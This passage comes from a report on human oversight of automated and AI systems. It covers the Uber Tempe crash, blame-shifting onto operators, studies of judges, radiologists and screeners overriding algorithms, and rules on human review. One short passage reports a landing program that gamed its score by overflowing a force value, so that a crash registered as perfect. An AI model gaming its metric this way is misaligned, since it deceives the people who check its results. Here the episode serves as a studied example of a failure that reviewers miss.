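| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded its record of where Herzberg had been. It could not calculate her movement from a single position, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a new record, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or bicycle would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

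Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

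Removing the delay alone would probably have made little difference. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency, and Uber had limited both how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. On a rough calculation, a car braking within those limits from that moment would still have hit her at over 30 mph, while immediate full braking would have stopped it just in time.

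The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided her in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but when the British organisation Thatcham Research restaged the crash with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

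### Who could have prevented it

Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers said that the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

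The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure allows for the bend the car was leaving, since drivers in a bend rarely look beyond their own lane. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Seventy-three uneventful trips may well explain why she relaxed, but she also chose to stream a show at work, against a company rule.

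The designers could have made the software keep the record of Herzberg's positions when her label changed, and allow for people crossing mid-road. They had good reason to, because Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians and the operators regularly met them. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, run after it knew what had gone wrong, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

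Uber's managers had removed several other protections. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. To run more cars, Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, with a tablet to make the recording easier. Skitka's pairs of students missed as many events as people working alone, so a second employee would not necessarily have seen Herzberg. But a colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing, and the NTSB thought that a second person would also have reminded the driver of the job.

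Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and routine checks might have found more. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. The division that ran the tests had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager.

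Arizona could have demanded evidence that the tests were safe, but its 2015 rules required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. From March 2018, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement declaring, among other things, that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe state after a failure. Companies that put a person in the car were exempt from even this modest requirement, so Uber submitted nothing, yet the state had no means of knowing whether operators were paying attention. California already required a permit, training for operators and earlier tests under controlled conditions.

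The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there as a contributing factor. Signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and she had taken methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgment.

The crash would probably not have happened if Vasquez had been watching, but it would probably also have been avoided if Volvo's braking had been on or if the software had tracked Herzberg properly. Showing that one person could have prevented an accident therefore does not show how much blame that person deserves.

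Uber later addressed most of these points. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. It kept Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay and put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had thought Volvo's braking was incompatible with its own system because their radars interfered with each other, but its engineers solved this by changing the frequency of Uber's radars.

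### Who faced charges

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

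Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that at the hearing the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had left her alone in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

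Both could be right. An individual operator can decide not to look at a phone, but a company with 254 operators in Tempe cannot expect all of them to stay attentive on every shift, and has to plan for lapses.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest operator, who may have had little control over the system, absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for its failure. This protects the reputation of the technology instead of the person.

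One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose of the aircraft until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, as recovery required, the warning started again. The control sticks also gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. The manufacturer had begun replacing the sensors on this type of aircraft, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

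Elish thinks certification encourages this pattern. Regulators certify an autopilot on its own, and they count it as working correctly if it hands over control with the specified warning time. When the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the system. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days of the crash that Uber was probably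 not at fault.

The concept fits the criminal outcome in Tempe well, since Vasquez was the only person convicted and Uber faced no charge, but it fits her actual control over the car less well. The pilots of Flight 447 were trying to save their aircraft with confusing information, whereas Vasquez had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, but was looking elsewhere. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the tablet she used for work. The final evidence makes her share of the fault larger than it first appeared.

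The technology also drew criticism. The NTSB attributed the contributing failures at Uber to an inadequate safety culture, Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests, and Uber redesigned its software. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and by 2019 the official account of the crash spread responsibility widely. The crash therefore only partly fits her idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez deserved blame for looking away, but she alone faced criminal charges for a crash that also depended on decisions by Uber and Arizona.

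### A jury divides the blame

A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, but a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage. A Florida jury did so in August 2025 in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Claims Journal (2026) reports that jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. They ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

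The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the system could do (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). Tesla maintained that McGee was solely to blame (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*, 2026). The jury gave weight to both arguments by splitting the blame. McGee was mostly at fault, but a company that sells a system needing supervision also bears some responsibility for how people supervise it.

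In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment, especially since the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The Chamber, in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek.

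Uber had more control over Vasquez than Tesla had over McGee. Tesla sold McGee a car, whereas Uber hired Vasquez, trained her, set her tasks and pointed a camera at her face. A civil jury might therefore have given Uber more than a third of the blame, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury had to decide.

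## What experts did with algorithmic advice, 2018 to 2026

Rafaela Vasquez missed her car's failure because she was looking elsewhere. Judges, social workers and radiologists advised by an algorithm have a better chance of catching its mistakes, because they know the subject, they usually have minutes rather than seconds, and nothing happens until they decide.

Such an expert can correct the machine's errors, pass them on, or add new ones by rejecting advice that was right. Leaving aside the cost of the expert's time, suppose that both kinds of mistake do equal harm and that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer. The earlier test for whether review is worthwhile, with fault rate p, hit rate h and false override rate f, then simplifies to

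h ÷ f > (1 − p) ÷ p

To reject more wrong advice than right advice overall, an expert has to reject wrong advice at more than 2.3 times the rate of right advice if the advice is wrong 30% of the time, and at more than 19 times the rate if it is wrong 5% of the time. Most of the systems that researchers have studied in this way date from before 2025, so their error rates are out of date, though people's habits in handling the advice may change more slowly.

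### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976 to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The version that took effect in March 2011 had 12 questions worth up to 24 points, according to Camner McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Judges saw only the resulting risk category. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a past failure to appear in court (2), a misdemeanour record (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) had 13 points and was moderate-risk. One more point, for lacking a verified means of support, made the same defendant high-risk.

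In June 2011 a state law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants whom a risk assessment tool rated low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases were in those categories, but judges had been releasing only 32% of these defendants without money bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that releases rose by 4 percentage points after the reform and would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the tool. By early 2016 more than half of the initial gain had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020), and judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

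The recommendation did have some effect on judges' decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separated this effect from that of the score. Judges already knew each defendant's risk category before June 2011, so the law gave them no new information. It also made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so their cases serve as a comparison. In the cases the law covered, lenient decisions (release without money bail) rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or by about half. Even a 15-point rise would have taken them from 32% to only 47% of these cases.

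Albright thinks judges were responding to the risk of blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's mistake is visible, but nobody can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court. The recommendation let judges share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the algorithm protects the judge from blame. But Albright infers this motive from the pattern of decisions, and some judges may instead have deferred to the law.

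Jailing defendants also prevents anyone from gathering the evidence needed to assess the judges as overseers. A defendant in custody can't miss a court date, so nobody can count how many of the judges' harsher decisions were mistakes.

The data show that judges used their discretion differently by race. Among defendants with identical risk scores, the lenient recommendation helped Black defendants less than white ones. In a 2019 version of Albright's study, as described by The Intercept, judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail if the defendant was Black. In the 2024 version, Albright attributes the gap mainly to differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. On either account, judges introduced a disparity that following the recommendation would have avoided.

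Experts sometimes override an algorithm for reasons other than correcting an error. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as likely to reoffend, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge who departs from the score for that reason may agree with its prediction but think a long sentence would be unjust.

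### Laypeople with a risk score

Green and Chen measured accuracy directly in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), using 500 real defendants whose outcomes they already knew. They recruited 554 people online, without selecting for legal expertise, and paid them more for better predictions. For each of 25 defendants, participants estimated the chance that the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. The score was mediocre but typical of those that courts use. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, it would rate the first as riskier about 67% of the time.

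People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Those who were more confident in their predictions tended to be less accurate.

Green and Chen calculated how far the score moved people's estimates for each defendant:

influence = (t − c) ÷ (r − c)

Here t is the average estimate from people who saw the score, c is the average from people who did not, and r is the score. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, people with it say 40%, and the score is 50%, the influence is 0.5, because 40% is halfway between 30% and 50%.

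A score higher than people's own estimates influenced them 25.9% more strongly when the defendant was Black. People were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the score for Black defendants. The score didn't use race, so this bias came from how people used it.

Green and Chen's follow-up the same year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and several ways of presenting the score. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were without help. To correct the score's errors, an overseer has to adjust their reliance on it to how accurate it is, but participants did not do this in any version. Judges and loan officers may do better, since they have training and experience that these participants lacked.

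### Call screeners with a broken score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of a scoring tool's errors. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, the tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20. If it scored a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or above, it marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

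It later emerged that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had been showing the wrong score for some families. Most of the wrong scores were close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

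Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that they were right. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate it if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as they were if the label appeared correctly.

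Workers were less good at rejecting false alarms. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked as mandatory. They may have investigated so many false alarms partly because dropping one required a supervisor's approval. "Wrong" in this study means different from what the tool would have shown without the fault, and that result might also have been mistaken about the family.

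The workers did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports that should have received the mandatory label, up from 58% before. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could correct the scores because they heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history in the county's records. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Because the study examined a real fault after the fact, it can't establish which of these mattered most.

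The workers seem to have corrected the scores one family at a time without realizing the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had shown them the data behind each score. But they add that workers might then have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records.

### Recruiters and lenders who knew the AI was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that they knew to be discriminatory. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

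The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well. About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

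The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic AI, which graded men and Germans higher, led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

The AI had these effects even though people followed it loosely. When one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but they earned no more than people who had no AI, while still picking up some of the bias in the advice.

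A small financial incentive to ignore the warning about discrimination may explain part of this. The generic AI was the more accurate of the two, at about 91% to 92% against 84.5%. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants tended to put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

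### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Radiologists who check an AI system's reading of a scan have years of training in making that judgment. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

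The last column below combines the results for right and wrong suggestions. The supposed AI scored 70% by design.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected, but made little difference to how often they replaced a correct suggestion with a wrong rating. Only the very experienced group did as well as the supposed AI, and even they misrated over half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Radiologists often disagree about BI-RADS ratings even without an AI, so the suggestions probably didn't cause some of these errors.

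In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Confident predictions improved diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse. The clinical history did improve diagnoses.

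The radiologists made two mistakes that partly offset each other. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came largely from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A suspicious shadow on the X-ray triples the odds to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. If the AI also reports the disease, based on independent evidence that triples the odds again, the chance rises to 50%. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its report adds nothing, and the chance is still 25%. A radiologist who doesn't know how much the two readings overlap can't tell which figure is right.

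Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI assistance. The chest X-ray model they used is now old. A more accurate one would change which cases should go to the AI, but radiologists would still need to learn how to weigh its advice.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

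If experts lose skill by working with an AI, they will also become less able to correct it. Bainbridge raised this worry about industrial operators in 1983, and in 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published some evidence from medicine. They studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

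The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop could be small or very large.

The comparison was not randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, but doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This suggests that the patients did differ.

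Even if the decline was real, three months is a short time for a very experienced doctor to lose a skill. Doctors used to a machine that highlights growths may instead have searched less actively when it was off. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but doctors would miss the same growths in their patients in the meantime.

### A breast-screening trial that worked

In Sweden's MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, radiologists did better with AI than without it. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. For a randomly chosen half of the trial's about 106,000 women, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

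| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, with about one more false alarm, and required 44% fewer readings. Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm, so extra detections alone don't prove a benefit, and the figures for cancers diagnosed between screenings matter too. Those figures, which the team published in 2026, suggest that radiologists did not miss more of the dangerous cancers despite doing far fewer readings. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

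The AI mainly determined where radiologists spent their time. By concentrating the cancers in a smaller set of scans, it may also have reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found among mammogram specialists.

MASAI is good evidence for this way of organising screening, but weaker evidence about oversight. The trial compared radiologists with and without an AI. It didn't test the AI alone, and it wasn't designed to measure how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

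### Hundreds of experiments combined

Human-AI combinations can do better than people working alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined both comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together on one measure of performance.

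To put results from different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual results, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, people or AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

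One set of experiments by other researchers illustrates both outcomes with the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel review task, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, for a net loss of four correct answers in every 100. On the bird task, they gained a net 17 in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This seems plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

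The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, though the gain could be due to chance. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is the form of oversight most laws assume. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

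In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find papers and extract the results, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53), and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models will be older than those people use today.

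In the newer experiments, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. But they may not help people spot errors, since in Bansal's experiment they made people more likely to accept the AI's answers whether those were right or wrong.

Both meta-analyses measure average performance, but organisations often want an overseer to prevent rare errors that do enormous harm. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a person who prevents such errors may be worth including even if average accuracy falls, but their results do not establish whether people prevent them.

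### When experts improved on the machine

People's ability to correct a machine depended a great deal on whether they had useful information that it lacked.

| Who decided | What they knew that the machine did not | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople predicting defendants' behaviour | The defendant's race and gender | Less accurate than the score, with added racial bias |
| Recruiters and lenders with the fair AI | The applicant's gender and nationality | Preference for Germans remained |
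| Radiologists reading chest X-rays | The patient's clinical history, in some cases | The history improved diagnoses |
| Child-welfare screeners | The phone call and the family's correct records | Many wrong scores corrected |

The laypeople and recruiters had almost nothing to add except facts that a fair decision should usually ignore. This made the experiments they took part in a hard test of human oversight, but a realistic one for any organisation whose reviewers see only the data the machine has already used.

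Extra information helps most when it visibly conflicts with the machine's output. A screener who sees a long history of investigations next to a low score has reason to doubt the score. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had only the mammogram, and wrong ratings looked much like correct ones. Even an obvious warning may not be enough if the overseer has no reason to act on it. The recruiters knew the generic AI was biased, and Kentucky's judges often rejected lenient advice that could get them blamed for a defendant's later crime.

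The relative skill of people and AI is the condition most likely to change as AI improves. Judging by the meta-analyses, asking a person to approve decisions that the AI already makes better will usually lower average accuracy, unless that person has independent information. The same problem arises when people approve coding agents' actions. Organisations can preserve independent information by giving reviewers access to original records and time to read them, but preserving the skill to interpret those records may be harder. Allegheny County's screeners had learned the job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether workers hired after its introduction would catch as many of its mistakes.

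## Why an expert reviewer does not replace regulation, 2019 to 2026

Allegheny County's call screeners corrected many wrong scores, but only one family at a time, apparently without realising that the tool was broken. A good reviewer can protect the people whose cases they handle while the same fault keeps affecting everyone else. Managers and regulators still have to find the fault, decide whether the county should keep using the tool, and answer for any harm. Many governments have nonetheless written rules that rely mainly on the reviewer.

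### What governments ask of reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world and sorted them by the role they give to a person.

| What the policy does | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Stresses that a person keeps discretion | 14 | The *Loomis* ruling in Wisconsin |
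| Asks for "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

The counts do not show how common each approach is. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern American risk-scoring tools that Green included because they were controversial.

An agency can technically comply with a rule against "solely" automated decisions by using almost any reviewer, and a rule about discretion only requires that the reviewer be free to disagree. "Meaningful" involvement sounds stricter, but none of the seven documents defines it precisely. Green finds three recurring conditions in them: the reviewer must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice.

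Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. Judges can already override risk scores, and in Kentucky they did so in ways that widened racial gaps. Understanding how a model works may not help either. Besides Bansal's experiment on explanations, Green cites one in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its mistakes. The policies also ask people to weigh everything, but in several studies of simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight than other considerations.

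The research is more mixed than Green suggests in saying that the "vast majority" of it supports this objection. In both of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses, people with AI did better than people alone, and Green mentions Allegheny County's screeners only in passing. The evidence does support the narrower claim that an agency cannot assume its reviewers will catch errors and has to test whether they do.

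The second objection is that requiring human review can make a bad system look safe enough to use. In *Loomis*, the court worried that risk scores might be inaccurate and unfair, then allowed them because judges could disagree. Green finds this circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any. The court could answer that a score may inform a sentence without determining it, but it would then need to know how much the score had influenced the judge, which judges cannot reliably report.

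Green similarly argues that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs frequent overrides or stop using it, though many agencies present overrides as proof that people remain in charge. This false reassurance matters because lawmakers want oversight to encourage adoption. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that the EU expects oversight to build trust in AI as well as reduce risks.

### The best of both, or the worst

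Lawmakers often add a person to an automated system because they expect the combination to be as fast and consistent as a machine and as flexible as a person. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the nickname for lists like Fitts's. The person can just as easily slow the machine down, or make its decisions less consistent through bias.

A 2017 collision shows how a person and a machine can fail together. The destroyer USS John McCain had a new navigation system that kept making errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this mode removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations without noticing. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that two helmsmen missed it. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. It was reasonable to distrust the system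 and to have a manual mode, but using that mode made the ship less safe.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what role a human in the loop should serve before requiring one, because different roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision only has to understand it. A person whose role is to take the blame doesn't need to understand the decision or be able to change it.

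Even "correcting errors" covers several jobs. A reviewer may fix an output that is simply wrong, counteract a bias, or adapt a generally sound output to an unusual case. For example, software may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which a doctor would know to be false for a practising Jehovah's Witness. A doctor who can make that correction might still be poor at noticing bias.

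Professionals who want to keep their jobs may instead argue that they are needed to catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues do not object to protecting jobs, but they want people to argue for it openly. Lawmakers who believe the argument about mistakes may overlook the option of requiring better software.

### Rules for trains, reactors and medical devices

Some American regulators already write rules for the person and the machine together. The railway regulator requires designers of automatic train-control systems to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time and to give timely feedback on what the system has done and why. Designers must also limit displays to seven colours and put urgent information in the centre of the operator's view. Companies must keep hazard logs and record their assumptions about human performance, so that they can later compare those assumptions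 with what happened. Few rules on human review of algorithms require a similar comparison.

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator began requiring certain applicants for construction permits to design control rooms according to current research on how people use equipment. Its guidelines for reviewing such designs run to 563 pages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of some medical devices to show through testing that the intended users can operate them effectively. It leaves most design details to the manufacturer, since patients, nurses and surgeons use devices in very different settings.

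Crootof and colleagues present these as successes, although they do not compare accident rates before and after the rules. They also acknowledge that such regulation is expensive and comes from fields where failures kill people. A regulator can count derailments much more easily than it can measure whether a reviewer protects someone's dignity or treats them fairly. The examples therefore show that a law can require much more than a person's presence, but they do not show how much harm the extra requirements prevent.

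### Knowing the work but not the machine

Years of experience do not necessarily teach a pilot or a radiologist how a particular program fails. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing initially blamed the pilots. Investigators found a design flaw in MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software. Boeing had misled the aviation regulator about MCAS, and the training materials for pilots did not explain it adequately. In later simulator tests, pilots used the wrong procedures for emergencies involving MCAS.

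Software can also fail in ways that no human would. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to land a simulated plane on an aircraft carrier with as little force as possible. It used so much force that the number overflowed the computer's memory and registered as a very small one. The crash therefore earned a perfect score, and an experienced pilot who saw only that score would have had no reason to object.

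Experts may also misjudge how often a system fails. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers believed the system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct.

Training can help with all of this, and Boeing now recommends simulator sessions for 737 Max pilots. But training can only cover failures that someone has already found, and finding them usually takes more cases than one person sees.

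### What one reviewer's cases cannot show

Suppose that software wrongly accuses 10% of honest benefit claimants in one group of fraud, and 20% in another. These are its false-positive rates. The number of honest claimants needed from each group to detect the gap is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

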